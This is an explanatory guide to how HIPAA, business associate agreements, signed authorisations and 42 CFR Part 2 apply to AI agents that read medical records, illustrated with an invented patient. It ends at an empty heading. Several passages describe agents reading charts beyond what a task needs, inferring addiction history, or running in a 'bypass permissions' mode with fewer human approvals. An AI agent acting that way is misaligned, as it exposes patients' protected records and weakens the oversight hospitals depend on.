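# HIPAA and health-data access rules for AI agents: consent, authorisation scopes and enforcement

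## HIPAA, medical records and AI agents: the background

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, or HIPAA, is the main US federal law on the privacy and security of medical records. Together with the rules that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has made under it, HIPAA determines when a hospital, doctor or health insurer may use or share a patient's records, and what duties they have to the patient. Congress wrote it with people and organisations in mind, but AI agents now read the same records. These agents are programs built on a language model that choose and carry out steps, such as searching a chart or filing a form, with little human direction. The law determines what an agent may read and for what purpose, while technical standards determine what a hospital's server will actually release. Most of the difficulty with agents arises where the two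 differ.

### What HIPAA requires, and of whom

HIPAA protects medical records mainly through three sets of rules. The Privacy Rule, which HHS first issued in December 2000, limits how organisations may use and disclose records without the patient's permission, and gives patients rights over their records, including the right to get a copy. The Security Rule followed in 2003 and requires administrative, physical and technical safeguards. It covers only electronic records, not paper or speech (HHS, *Summary of the HIPAA Security Rule*). The Breach Notification Rule requires an organisation that improperly discloses unsecured records to tell the patients within 60 days of discovering the breach. The organisation must also tell HHS, and the news media if the breach affects more than 500 residents of one state. HHS presumes that an improper disclosure is a breach unless the organisation can show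 a low probability that the records were compromised.

Two of the three rules are changing. Hughes (2026) reported in *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps* that HHS updated the Privacy Rule in November 2026, adding provisions on sharing records with apps. HHS also proposed a stricter Security Rule in 2025. ElderLawAnswers' *How AI Is Changing the Privacy of Your Health Records* gives July 2027 as the projected date for final action, but that date has slipped before.

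The organisations that HIPAA binds first are covered entities. eCFR's *§ 160.103 Definitions*, from the government's online text of federal regulations, lists three kinds:

- health plans, which include private insurers and public programmes such as Medicare;
- health care clearinghouses, which convert billing data from one format to another;
- health care providers who send health information electronically in connection with certain standard transactions, such as an insurance claim or a check on a patient's coverage.

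Under the last item, a therapist who takes only cash, and neither sends electronic claims nor has anyone send them for her, is not a covered entity, however sensitive her files. Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations* reproduces commentary in which HHS explained that it understood many other bodies use identifiable health information, but that the statute gave it authority over only these three groups. HIPAA also binds business associates, the contractors that handle records on a covered entity's behalf.

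HIPAA does not apply to many organisations that hold health information. Its definition of "health information" mentions life insurers, employers and schools, but none of these is a covered entity in that role (an employer's health plan is). Makers of fitness trackers and consumer chatbots are also generally outside HIPAA, unless they work for a covered entity. Other laws can still apply to organisations outside HIPAA. For example, the Federal Trade Commission enforces similar breach-notification duties against companies that sell personal health records to consumers.

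HIPAA protects what it calls protected health information, or PHI. Information counts as PHI only if a provider, health plan, employer or clearinghouse created or received it. It must relate to someone's past, present or future health, to the care that person received, or to payment for the care. It must also identify the person or give a reasonable basis for working out who it is. PHI can take any form, including a database entry, a fax or a remark in a corridor. The definition excludes a few categories, including the employment records that a covered entity keeps as an employer and records about people dead for more than 50 years.

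Whether HIPAA covers health information depends on who holds it as well as on its content. A blood-sugar result in a hospital's system is PHI. If the patient types the same number into a consumer app whose maker has no tie to a covered entity, HIPAA places no duty on that maker.

HIPAA's duties fall on a "person", which the regulation defines as a human being, a trust or estate, a partnership, a corporation, or another public or private entity. An AI agent is none of these, so any duties fall on its operator, the person or organisation that runs the agent and is legally responsible for it.

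### How software reaches a record

Most US patients' records are now in an electronic health record system, a database that a hospital or practice buys from a vendor. Staff use it to write notes, order tests and prepare bills. For a long time each vendor stored this data in its own way, so outside software needed custom work to read it.

The FHIR standard (pronounced "fire") largely removed that obstacle. It splits a record into typed items called resources. A laboratory result is an Observation, a diagnosis is a Condition, and the patient's name and date of birth are in a Patient resource. A FHIR server holds the database or provides access to it, and answers requests over the web. The request below asks for every result of one blood test for one patient. In it, 4548-4 is the standard code for HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over about three months.

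`GET /Observation?patient=patient123&code=4548-4`

The server returns a structured list with dates, values and units. If the software requests Observations without the code, it gets all of them, including blood pressure, smoking status and perhaps the score on a depression questionnaire. Free text, such as a clinic letter, comes back as a document containing everything the doctor put in it.

The server also has to check that each request is authorised. A patient could give an app her password to the hospital's patient website, but the app could then do everything she can do, and its visits would look like hers. OAuth 2.0, a general internet standard, avoids this by having the app send her to the hospital's own login page, where she signs in and approves the request without giving the app her password. The hospital's authorisation server then issues the app a token, a string of characters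 that the app attaches to each later request. The FHIR server checks the token and answers or refuses. A hospital's internal software can get a token without a patient signing in, because an administrator has registered the software beforehand.

SMART on FHIR is the standard that applies OAuth to medical records. Google Cloud's developer guide, *Connect to applications using SMART on FHIR*, includes a sample token. The decoded token lists the issuer, the user (a doctor), the patient, the times of issue and expiry, and a scope, which is a short string specifying the kinds of record and the actions allowed. The sample's scope lets the software read and write every type of resource in that one patient's record, and the token expires exactly a year after it is issued. The sample is an illustration rather than evidence of normal practice, but it shows how much access a single approval can grant.

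The permission a server gives in this way is an access grant. It is a technical permission that makes the server respond to requests, and it does not determine whether the law allows the operator to have the records. The two are easy to confuse because "authorisation" has several meanings. Engineers use the word when a server lets software in. Under HIPAA, an authorisation is a patient's signed, written permission for a use that the Privacy Rule does not otherwise allow. Insurers give "prior authorisation" when they agree in advance to pay for something. A program can have any one of these without the others.

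### What an AI agent does that earlier software did not

An ordinary app makes the requests that its programmers wrote. An app that displays test results requests them in the same form every time, and anyone can check what it reads by looking at the code. An agent starts from a goal and works out its requests as it goes. If its task is to show that a patient's diabetes is hard to control, it may fetch the glucose results, open a clinic note for context, find a hospital stay mentioned there, and fetch the discharge letter from that stay, even though nobody decided beforehand that it should read that letter.

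An agent also combines sources, which can reveal information that no single source was meant to disclose. Buprenorphine in a medication list often indicates treatment for opioid addiction, though some forms of the drug treat pain, so an agent could infer the addiction without opening a record from an addiction clinic. Many agents also keep a memory between tasks, so a fact from one patient's chart can persist outside the record system and its controls.

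An agent can draft a note, fill in a form or send a message, and its output can become part of the record it was reading. *AI Chatbots and HIPAA* (2026), a guide from the law firm Holland & Hart, concludes that patients probably have a right to see an AI-generated summary once someone saves it in the chart and relies on it for decisions. An error in a saved summary stays in the chart, where the next person or agent may read it.

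Older programs such as billing software have combined sources and written to records for decades, but a programmer specified each step, so a privacy officer could approve the steps. With an agent, the officer approves a goal and a set of permissions before the agent chooses the steps.

Such agents are already on sale. Epic, a major vendor of record systems, has agents named Emmie, Art and Penny, and in October 2026 it launched a way for them to fetch information and perform tasks in other companies' applications, according to Landi (2026), in *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*. It is harder to say how many hospitals rely on agents. The usual headline figure, from the American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, is that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices in 2026, up from 38% in 2023. That figure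 covers AI of every kind, most often for summarising research and writing up visits. Ashoo (2026), in *Disclosure Without Control*, found that 9 of the 81 percentage points were physicians unsure which uses their practices had adopted. Agent use was far lower in a December 2025 Microsoft study cited by McHugh and Higley (2026) in *Four Digital Transformation Lessons for Healthcare Agentic AI*, with 3% of health-system leaders actively deploying agents and about 75% piloting or exploring them. The 3% is about a year old and probably out of date, because the field changes quickly.

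KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a survey from early 2026, found that 32% of US adults had turned to a chatbot for health information in the past year, and 13% had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes. Among those who had shared such information, 65% were worried about its privacy. OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon now offer health assistants, and such tools typically let users connect their medical records directly, according to the trade news site Healthcare Dive.

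### A worked example

Ruth Keller, an invented patient, is 58 and takes insulin for diabetes. She has seen a psychologist at her hospital for two years. Nine years ago she completed treatment for opioid addiction at a specialised clinic, which later sent the hospital a summary. Her record has four parts, which the law treats differently from one another.

| Part of Ruth's record | Where it sits | Legal position in outline |
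| --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetes diagnosis, prescriptions, visit notes | The hospital's record system | Ordinary PHI |
| Laboratory results, including HbA1c | The hospital's record system | Ordinary PHI |
| Psychotherapy notes | The psychologist's separate file | PHI; most uses need a signed authorisation of their own |
| Addiction-treatment record | The clinic, with a summary in the hospital's system | A separate federal rule, 42 CFR Part 2, generally stricter than HIPAA |

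The psychotherapy row covers only psychotherapy notes, which eCFR's *§ 164.501 Definitions* limits to a mental health professional's notes on the content of a counselling session, kept separate from the rest of the record. The definition excludes session times, prescriptions, and any summary of the diagnosis, treatment plan or progress. Ruth's ordinary chart can therefore show that she sees a psychologist, how often and for what, while the notes themselves stay in a separate file.

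Ruth's doctor has prescribed a continuous glucose monitor, a small sensor on the arm that measures blood sugar every few minutes. Her insurer will pay for it only with prior authorisation. The hospital gives the paperwork to an AI agent, which an outside vendor runs under contract. The agent has to read Ruth's chart, find the evidence the insurer's policy requires, and complete and send the form. The required evidence is her diagnosis, her insulin prescription and two recent HbA1c results. The hospital can't predict what the next form will need, so the agent's access grant covers the whole chart, including the addiction summary. The device is for Ruth's care, but HIPAA's definition of "payment" expressly includes preauthorisation. Such filings are moving into software. *Prior authorization in the real world* (Hughes, 2026) describes a January 1 deadline for insurers to adopt new prior-authorisation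 technology.

Ruth also has her own agent, a health assistant she subscribes to from a consumer software company that has no contract with the hospital or the insurer. Before she sees a new diabetes specialist, she wants the assistant to read her record, write a one-page history and suggest questions. She requests the whole record because she doesn't know which parts will matter. The assistant connects through the hospital's login page, using OAuth, and will store what it reads for the next visit. Ruth's HbA1c results are then held by both the hospital, which must protect them as PHI, and the software company, which has no such duty under HIPAA.

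The two agents may run on the same language model and send the same requests to the same server. The example raises these questions:

- Whom does each agent work for in the eyes of the law: the hospital, the vendor or Ruth?
- Which uses of her record need Ruth's permission, and in what form must she give it?
- How much of the record can Ruth require the hospital to release to an assistant of her choice?
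- How much of the chart may the hospital's agent read in order to file one form about a glucose monitor?
- If Ruth agrees to share her laboratory results and refuses to share her addiction history, can anyone record that choice in a form that software will apply?
- Can an access grant separate the HbA1c results from the addiction summary, or limit an agent to a single purpose?
- If someone asks a year later who opened the summary, will the hospital's logs distinguish the agent from the employee who started it?
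- May the hospital turn Ruth's assistant away because it distrusts the company behind it?
- Can a program check that either agent is keeping to the rules while it works?
- If the hospital's agent sends the addiction summary to the insurer, who has broken the law, and who can do anything about it?

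## Whom the agent works for: provider, contractor or patient

HIPAA's duties fall on an agent's operator and depend on whom the operator is working for, so the law can treat Ruth's two agents differently even if their software is identical. The operator may be the covered entity itself, a contractor of the covered entity, or a company working for the patient. One company can be a hospital's contractor for some records and a patient's supplier for others, so its duties depend on the particular record and task.

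### The operator's position

The simplest arrangement is a hospital that runs the agent itself. Suppose Ruth's hospital installs an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, on its own servers. Her chart then never leaves the hospital. Under the definitions on eCFR, a disclosure happens only when information goes "outside the entity holding the information", so the agent's reading is an internal use, as a billing clerk's would be. The model's developer never handles a record and has no HIPAA duties here. HIPAA's "workforce" consists of employees, volunteers, trainees and other persons under the organisation's direct control, so it includes the employee who starts the agent but not the agent itself, which is software. The hospital is responsible for the agent as a piece of its equipment.

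In the worked example, an outside vendor runs the hospital's agent, which makes the vendor a business associate. HIPAA defines a business associate as a person outside the covered entity's workforce, usually a company, that creates, receives, maintains or transmits PHI on the entity's behalf for a function HIPAA regulates. The regulation's examples include claims processing, billing, data analysis and practice management. The definition also covers lawyers, accountants, consultants and similar advisers whose work involves PHI.

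That definition does not require a contract, so a vendor that reads Ruth's chart to file her form is a business associate even if no one has signed anything. A hospital that gives the vendor the chart without an agreement has broken the Privacy Rule. Because the definition includes the word "maintains", cloud vendors that only store PHI are also business associates, as the law firm McDonald Hopkins explains in *Who is a HIPAA business associate?*. A company that only carries data generally is not, because the definition covers transmission services only if they need routine access to the PHI. Nor is a doctor who receives records to treat the patient, so Ruth's new diabetes specialist does not become the hospital's contractor when the hospital sends her the chart.

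The maker of Ruth's own assistant receives her records because she asked for them and does nothing for the hospital, so the assistant is in neither position. The HIPAA rule of November 2026 calls such software a personal health application. *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) describes this as a consumer-directed app that no covered entity or business associate manages.

### What a business associate agreement must contain

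A covered entity may let a contractor handle PHI only if it first obtains "satisfactory assurance" that the contractor will safeguard it, in the words of the regulation that Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations* reproduces. The assurance normally takes the form of a business associate agreement, and section 164.504(e) prescribes its contents. The agreement must set out what the contractor may do with the PHI. It can't permit anything that the Privacy Rule would forbid the covered entity to do itself, apart from narrow exceptions for the contractor's own administration and for pooling data from several covered entities. The contractor must promise to:

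- use and disclose PHI only as the agreement or the law allows;
- safeguard it, and follow the Security Rule for electronic PHI;
- report breaches, security incidents and any use outside the agreement;
- hold its subcontractors to the same restrictions;
- help the covered entity give patients copies, corrections and a list of certain disclosures;
- follow the Privacy Rule when it carries out one of the covered entity's own duties under that rule;
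- open its books to HHS;
- return or destroy the PHI at the end, if that is feasible.

The covered entity must also be able to end the contract if the contractor violates a material term. HHS publishes model clauses in its *Sample Business Associate Agreement Provisions*, but a covered entity and an AI company can add their own terms.

OpenAI's standard agreement of November 2024 shows how a laboratory divides responsibility with its customers, though its list of eligible products is out of date. The customer guarantees that it has obtained every consent or signed authorisation the processing needs, and that no restriction it has agreed to with a patient will affect what OpenAI does with the records. Both sides agree to treat whatever the customer sends as the minimum OpenAI needs. These terms leave the legal judgement with the customer, which is reasonable, since OpenAI has no way to know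 why a hospital wants a given record processed. But if the hospital has promised Ruth not to use her addiction summary for billing, the hospital has to keep the summary away from the agent, because the agreement doesn't require OpenAI to catch a breach of that promise.

The same document allows only trained and suitably licensed individuals to use the service, or its output, for healthcare work, which includes claims processing. That clause seems written for people who use the service directly. If an agent drafts and files a form unsupervised, it is hard to say which individual "used" the output, so a cautious hospital would have a qualified employee approve the form before filing. The customer also may not present the output as human work.

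### Why signing one does not make a use lawful

An agreement lets the hospital give records to a contractor, but it doesn't make every use of them lawful. Suppose every company involved in Ruth's glucose-monitor form has signed an agreement, and the agent attaches her addiction summary to the form. The disclosure may still be illegal, because the insurer did not need the summary and a stricter federal rule may protect it.

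OpenAI warns companies that use its API (the interface through which other software calls its models) that accepting the agreement does not by itself make an application compliant. Anthropic, in *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)*, likewise makes the customer responsible for using its services lawfully.

Nor can the hospital sign and look away. Under the text in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, a covered entity is itself out of compliance if it knew of a pattern of conduct by the contractor that materially breached the agreement, unless it took reasonable steps to stop it and, if those failed, ended the contract where feasible. A hospital whose logs show an agent repeatedly opening charts it has no reason to open would have trouble pleading ignorance. (It can sometimes also be liable for the contractor's own violations, a question for the discussion of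 liability.)

### Subcontractors: the model provider and the cloud host

The vendor that sells the hospital an agent often rents the language model from an AI lab, which may rent computers from a cloud company. If Ruth's chart passes through all three, each is a business associate, because HIPAA's definition expressly includes a subcontractor that handles PHI for another business associate.

The hospital needs an agreement with the vendor, the vendor needs one with the AI laboratory, and the laboratory needs one with the cloud host. The hospital does not need an agreement with the laboratory or the cloud host, and may never deal with either. Under OpenAI's agreement, OpenAI is a business associate when its customer is a hospital, and a subcontractor when its customer is a vendor serving hospitals.

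Since each company must bind the next to the same restrictions, a vendor should promise the hospital only what its own suppliers will accept. If the hospital forbids anyone to keep Ruth's data for more than a day, but the laboratory's standard terms require 30 days' storage for the chosen model, the vendor has to negotiate different terms, choose another model or refuse the hospital's condition. The hospital will find out about a mismatch only if it asks, because it is not a party to the contracts further down the chain.

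### What the AI laboratories offer in 2026

In September 2024 Anthropic offered a business associate agreement only for its API, and only to customers who qualified to have none of their data retained. Coverage in late 2026 is much broader. OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* lists six products, and Anthropic covers its API, its Enterprise plan and Claude in Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's platform for renting models.

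| Company | Products that can come with an agreement | Products without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT for Healthcare; ChatGPT Enterprise with a "Regulated Workspace"; ChatGPT for Clinicians; the API with modified data retention; versions of ChatGPT and the API for US government use | ChatGPT Business; consumer ChatGPT plans, which are not on the eligible list |
| Anthropic | Claude Enterprise with the HIPAA setting on; the HIPAA-ready API; Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Claude Team; the individual Free, Pro and Max plans |

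The entry for Anthropic's Team and individual plans comes from Anthropic's help centre, as quoted by BastionGPT, a vendor. The evidence for Microsoft and Google is weaker. IntuitionLabs, another vendor, reports that Microsoft's standing agreement covers Copilot for certain services and that Google Cloud signs agreements with customers for its AI products.

Getting an agreement has become easy. Anthropic's *HIPAA-ready Enterprise plans* describes a click-to-accept process with no sales or legal negotiation, and OpenAI has a similar one for API customers with an established history of use. It is harder to know what the agreement covers, because coverage varies by function within a single product. OpenAI's agreement covers agents that a customer builds in an eligible workspace, but not browser use by the cloud version of ChatGPT's "Work" mode, tasks that start automatically when something happens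 in a connected app, or an "improved memory" that draws on past chats. A hospital might want an agent to do all of these things. These lists change from month to month, so the restriction may change too, but for now a member of staff can take an agent outside the agreement by using the wrong feature.

Anthropic's agreement covers web search and ordinary chat, but not data that Claude sends to other companies through connectors, which let it use outside tools. It also covers Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, when an Enterprise customer with the proper configuration connects it directly to Anthropic. If a hospital connects Claude Code through Amazon's cloud instead, Anthropic's agreement does not apply and the hospital would need to seek one from Amazon.

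A feature can also be covered even if it reduces human oversight. Anthropic's agreement covers a "bypass permissions" mode, in which Claude Code acts with fewer approvals from the user. Anthropic explains that "covered" means only that the agreement applies, and leaves the customer to decide whether to allow the mode. A hospital could therefore let an agent process PHI with very little supervision and still comply with its contract.

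### Three hard cases

Suppose the company behind Ruth's assistant also sells the hospital a prior-authorisation agent. The company is a business associate when it handles her chart for the hospital, but is outside HIPAA when it handles the copy she requested. Health Data Management's *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps* (2026) notes that the November rule draws this line between apps used primarily by or for the individual and products acting for a healthcare organisation. The company could therefore add information from the hospital's agent to the consumer assistant's memory only if its agreement with the hospital permitted that use and HIPAA allowed it, even if both products belong to Ruth's account.

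The definition of a business associate includes a company that offers patients a personal health record on a covered entity's behalf. If the hospital hired the company to put an assistant in its patient portal, the company would therefore be a business associate even if Ruth were the only user. The case is harder if the hospital pays for Ruth's subscription but gets no data back and has no say in what the assistant does. The words "on behalf of" don't clearly resolve this, though payment alone looks like weak evidence that the company is working for the hospital. Lisa Bari of Innovaccer, a health-data company, complained on a conference panel, as Health Data Management reported, about firms that talk of patient access while selling products built mainly for transactions between healthcare organisations. Such marketing is a poor guide to a company's legal status, which is better judged from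 the contract and the flow of data.

If Ruth's doctor pastes her visit note into a personal account with a consumer chatbot, the hospital has disclosed PHI to an outside company without the required assurance. This is a violation even if the doctor was doing her job and the chatbot's answer was good, and it doesn't depend on whether the chatbot company has become a business associate. The company's status is less clear. It has received PHI that a doctor wanted processed for hospital work, which fits the literal definition of a business associate, but it offered a consumer service and never agreed to work for a hospital.

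According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Clinicians*, verified physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists in the United States can use the company's product for individual clinicians for free, and can sign an agreement themselves. This works for a doctor in solo practice, who is the covered entity if she bills electronically. If a hospital employs her, the hospital is the covered entity, and her personal agreement does not give it the assurance HIPAA requires unless she has authority to sign on its behalf. Without that authority, she may wrongly think she is covered.

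**An agent hands a task to another company's agent.** Suppose the hospital's agent can't read a scanned letter and sends it to another company's document-reading agent. If that company works for the vendor, it is a subcontractor and needs an agreement before the letter arrives. If the hospital's agent sends a prior-authorisation request to the agent of Ruth's insurer, no such agreement is needed, because the insurer is a covered entity acting for itself and the hospital is disclosing PHI to get paid. If the hospital's agent asks another agent what evidence insurers usually want for a glucose monitor, and includes nothing that could identify Ruth, it discloses no PHI.

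HIPAA expects a contract to be in place before data is disclosed, but an agent may choose its helper halfway through a task. The laboratory's agreement won't cover that disclosure, since Anthropic's excludes data sent to third parties through connectors, and OpenAI's 2024 terms also excluded third-party services. The practical solution is for the operator to list approved recipients and block the agent from sending PHI to any other. This gives up some of the flexibility that made the agent attractive, but it is hard to see how else an operator could comply. HIPAA places no such constraint on Ruth's own assistant, so only other laws and the assistant's own terms restrict it from passing her history to another consumer company.

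### Could an agent be a patient's personal representative?

HIPAA lets a "personal representative" exercise a patient's rights. Under section 164.502(g), a covered entity must generally treat the representative as the patient. An adult's representative is someone with authority under applicable law, usually state law, to make the patient's health care decisions. The representative can request records and sign authorisations, but only for PHI relevant to that authority. If Ruth's assistant had this status, the hospital would have to accept its signature as hers.

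The wording points strongly against treating an AI agent as a patient's personal representative, because a representative has to be a "person". Everything else in HIPAA's definition of that word can hold rights, owe duties and answer in court. An agent can do none of these, which weakens any argument that it fits the definition's last item, any "other entity, public or private". The section also lets a covered entity refuse to recognise a representative whom it reasonably believes may be abusing or neglecting the patient, which was plainly written with people in mind. Even if a state allowed software to make medical decisions, the agent would still have to be a "person" under the federal definition.

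A company is a "person", so the assistant's maker meets that requirement. But it has no legal authority to make decisions about Ruth's care, and she doesn't grant that authority by subscribing or by approving a login that lets the assistant fetch her records. If she lost the capacity to decide for herself, her daughter could become her personal representative under a health care power of attorney and use the same assistant to send a request for the chart. The hospital would then have to honour the daughter's request as Ruth's own.

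## Consent, signed authorisation and uses that need neither

HIPAA lets an AI agent do most of its work inside a hospital without the patient's permission. The hospital's agent can read Ruth's chart to file the glucose-monitor form without her agreement, and HIPAA does not require the hospital to tell her that an agent read it. The hospital needs her signature to use her record for certain other purposes, and stricter laws protect her addiction summary and, in some states, her whole chart.

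### Treatment, payment and health care operations

eCFR's *Uses and disclosures to carry out treatment, payment, or health care operations* gives the text of section 164.506, under which a covered entity may use PHI for those purposes without asking the patient. Treatment means providing, coordinating or managing care, including referrals and consultations between providers. Payment includes a provider's efforts to get reimbursed and an insurer's work on premiums, coverage and claims. Health care operations are a long list of activities that keep the organisation running, such as quality reviews, staff training, audits and business planning.

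An agent that summarises Ruth's chart before an appointment is doing treatment work, one that files her form is doing payment work, and one that checks last month's discharge letters for errors is doing operations work. The hospital needs no permission for any of this, because the rule depends on the purpose, whether a clerk or a program does the reading.

HIPAA is more restrictive when another organisation wants the record for its own purposes. The hospital may send Ruth's record to any provider for treatment, and to a provider or another covered entity for payment. It may send the record for another covered entity's operations only if both organisations have or had a relationship with Ruth and the information concerns that relationship. The purpose must also be fraud detection, compliance, or one of the quality and review activities at the top of the regulation's list of operations. If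 an agent run by Ruth's insurer asked for her chart to help plan new insurance products, the hospital would need her signed authorisation to send it. The hospital could use the same chart for its own business planning without her authorisation.

A looser rule covers relatives and friends. The hospital may tell Ruth's daughter what is directly relevant to her part in Ruth's care, generally after giving Ruth a chance to agree or object, which she can do orally. If Ruth isn't there to ask, the hospital may rely on professional judgement about her best interests. A telephone agent that tells the daughter an appointment time depends on this provision, so it needs a way to check whether Ruth has objected. A program probably cannot exercise "professional judgement" in her absence.

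Ruth can also ask the hospital to restrict how it uses her record for treatment, payment or operations, but the hospital can usually refuse. The main exception is that if she pays for a service in full herself, the hospital must honour her request not to send information about it to her insurer for payment or operations. An agent that gathers the whole chart for a later claim could easily violate that restriction.

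### Should hospitals have to ask?

HHS originally meant to require consent for all of this. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Privacy of Individually Identifiable Health Information* (2002) still lists section 164.506 under the heading "Consent for uses or disclosures". HHS amended the section in August 2002 to make consent optional, before most organisations had to comply. One reason was that the requirement would have stopped a pharmacist from preparing a phoned-in prescription for a new customer who had not yet signed a form. A hospital may still ask Ruth to agree to its use of AI agents, but her agreement can't replace a signed authorisation where HIPAA requires one.

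HHS's *Uses and Disclosures for Treatment, Payment, and Health Care Operations* justifies this arrangement by explaining that the Privacy Rule does not require permission where asking for it would cause "unnecessary interference with access to quality health care". A second argument is that consent at an admissions desk is rarely a real choice, since people who are ill sign what they are given. And if Ruth refused to let the agent file her form, a clerk would file it from the same chart, probably more slowly.

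Opponents can argue that agents have changed what the permission covers. An agent can read nine years of notes in seconds, which a clerk filling in a form has no time to do. It may also keep what it learns, and may pass the text through an AI laboratory and a cloud company that Ruth has never heard of. HHS could hardly have expected that much reading in 2002. Defenders can reply that the solution is to limit how much the agent reads, which is the job of the minimum necessary standard, rather than to ask Ruth. That reply seems right, but it does not help a patient who would object to the agent even if it read only three items.

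Many patients don't know whether their providers use AI. Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi (2026), in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, reported a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults from late June 2026. Only 16% said a provider had ever used AI in their care, while 37% said none had and 46% were not sure. Many physicians report using AI, so many of those who answered "no" are probably mistaken. Of the 16%, only 22% said they understood very or extremely well how their providers had used it.

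They do want to know. In the same survey 72% called it very or extremely important that a provider tell them about AI in their care. The share who thought a provider should tell them varied with the task:

| Task done with AI | Should tell the patient | Need not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Analysing scans | 81% | 10% |
| Making a diagnosis | 81% | 10% |
| Explaining laboratory results | 80% | 11% |
| Taking notes during a visit | 72% | 18% |
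| Ordering prescription refills | 64% | 25% |
| Scheduling an appointment | 56% | 33% |

Yam and colleagues did not ask about prior authorisation, but it resembles the office work in the last two rows of the table, where most people still wanted to be told about AI use. When asked how much say they had over AI in their care, 53% of respondents answered little or none. While 63% wanted more say, 21% were comfortable with what they had. Openness to AI in care may also be declining. A national poll by Ohio State's medical centre, summarised in the Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Polls* (2026), found 42% open to it, down from 52% in 2024.

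These results are stronger evidence for informing patients than for asking their permission. Most of the Pew questions were about being informed, and the question about having more say omitted what people might give up for it, such as a faster answer from the insurer. Informing patients would take little extra work, because hospitals already have to give them a notice of privacy practices that describes, with examples, how they use PHI. HIPAA doesn't require hospitals to cover AI agents in the notice, but they could add a paragraph about them now.

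### When HIPAA requires a signature

Outside the permitted uses, a covered entity needs a signed authorisation. HIPAA permits many other uses without one, including reports to public health agencies and some research, but marketing and the sale of PHI nearly always need a signature. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Uses and disclosures for which an authorization is required* (2020) sets out what the document must contain:

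- a specific and meaningful description of the information;
- who may disclose or use it;
- who may receive it;
- each purpose, for which "at the request of the individual" is enough if the patient started the process and prefers not to explain;
- an expiry date, or an event that ends the permission (research authorisations may put "none");
- the patient's signature and the date.

The form must also tell the patient that she can revoke it in writing, whether the organisation can make treatment or coverage depend on her signing, and that the recipient may pass the information on without HIPAA's protection. It must be in plain language. If the hospital asked for the authorisation, it must give her a copy.

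An authorisation is invalid if it has expired, if a required element is incomplete, or if the hospital knows that Ruth has revoked it or that something material in it is false. The hospital generally can't make treatment depend on her signing or combine the authorisation with another document. A sentence in the admission paperwork allowing an AI company to train on her chart would probably be invalid because it is combined with that paperwork, even if she signed at the bottom.

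The "approve" button on the hospital's login page could serve as a signed authorisation if the page included the required information, because HIPAA accepts electronic signatures that are valid under other law. The usual screen lists an app and some kinds of data, but rarely includes an expiry event, the right to revoke in writing or the risk of further disclosure. A hospital could add these. Ruth's own assistant doesn't need it to, because she is exercising her right of access, which obliges the hospital to release records, whereas a signed authorisation would only permit it to.

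The authorisation form should name the agent's operator as the recipient rather than the agent. Naming only "my health assistant" would not make clear which company is allowed to receive the data.

Revocation is harder to carry out with agents than with paper files. Suppose Ruth authorises the hospital to send her glucose readings to a device maker's research team, then revokes the authorisation by letter in March. The letter reaches the records office, but nobody updates the agent, so it sends April's readings as usual. That disclosure had no valid authorisation because the hospital knew of the revocation, even though its software had no record of it. The disclosures before March remain lawful because the hospital made them in reliance on her authorisation. HIPAA also doesn't require the device maker to delete its copy of the readings.

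If a manufacturer pays a hospital to have the hospital's portal agent recommend one brand of monitor to patients whose charts show diabetes, the hospital will usually need signed marketing authorisations that mention the payment. The regulation exempts a "face-to-face communication" from a covered entity to a patient, but HHS has not treated telephone calls or emails as face-to-face, so a hospital would be unwise to rely on the exemption for an agent that chats with patients by text.

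### Psychotherapy notes

The permission for treatment, payment and operations mostly does not cover psychotherapy notes. The psychologist who wrote them may use them to treat Ruth. The hospital may use them in supervised training for mental health students, or to defend itself if Ruth sues. Other exceptions cover a few situations, such as serious threats to safety. No exception covers filing a form for a glucose monitor, so the hospital's agent must not open the notes without an authorisation that covers them. The hospital can combine that authorisation only with another one for psychotherapy notes.

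The psychologist might want her own agent to summarise her notes before each session. If the model runs on the hospital's servers, this looks like use by the originator. If an outside vendor runs it, the hospital is disclosing the notes to a business associate, and the exception refers only to "use". Lawyers could argue either way, but a signed authorisation would avoid the dispute.

An AI scribe can also remove the protection by accident if it files a detailed account of the session in the ordinary chart instead of the psychologist's separate file. That account is ordinary PHI, and an agent preparing a claim may be able to read it without Ruth's signature.

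### Addiction-treatment records

Ruth's addiction summary comes under 42 CFR Part 2, the federal rule for records created by federally assisted addiction-treatment programmes. Part 2 generally requires written consent even for treatment, payment and operations, with exceptions such as medical emergencies. Many ordinary hospitals receive these records from treatment programmes, according to Mondaq's *Critical deadline to update notices of privacy practices*, so the rule matters to them too.

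Congress ordered HHS in 2020 to bring Part 2 closer to HIPAA. HHS issued the final rule in February 2024, and organisations had until 16 February 2026 to comply, according to The HIPAA Journal. The main change lets a patient sign one consent for all future treatment, payment and operations. ICD10monitor's *Important HIPAA Changes You Should Know About* adds that covered entities and business associates may then pass the records on under HIPAA's rules, and that the HHS Office for Civil Rights has gained stronger enforcement powers. Part 2 still bars using the records in legal proceedings against the patient unless she consents separately or a court orders it.

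Ruth finished treatment nine years ago, so any consent she signed then would predate the new form. If it named the hospital as recipient and treatment as the purpose, her doctors may read the summary, but an agent doing payment work probably may not, because the 2024 rule did not broaden old, narrow consents. If she now signs the single consent, Part 2 no longer stops the agent from reading the summary for payment, and the hospital doesn't have to keep records received under that consent separate from the rest of the chart. Ruth might sign so that her new specialist knows her history, without realising that she is also giving billing software access to the summary.

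Part 2 protects the clinic's records but not the fact of Ruth's addiction. If she told her diabetes doctor about it and he recorded it in a visit note, that note is generally ordinary PHI. An agent that complies with every limit on the summary can therefore lawfully get the same information from the note.

### Stricter state laws

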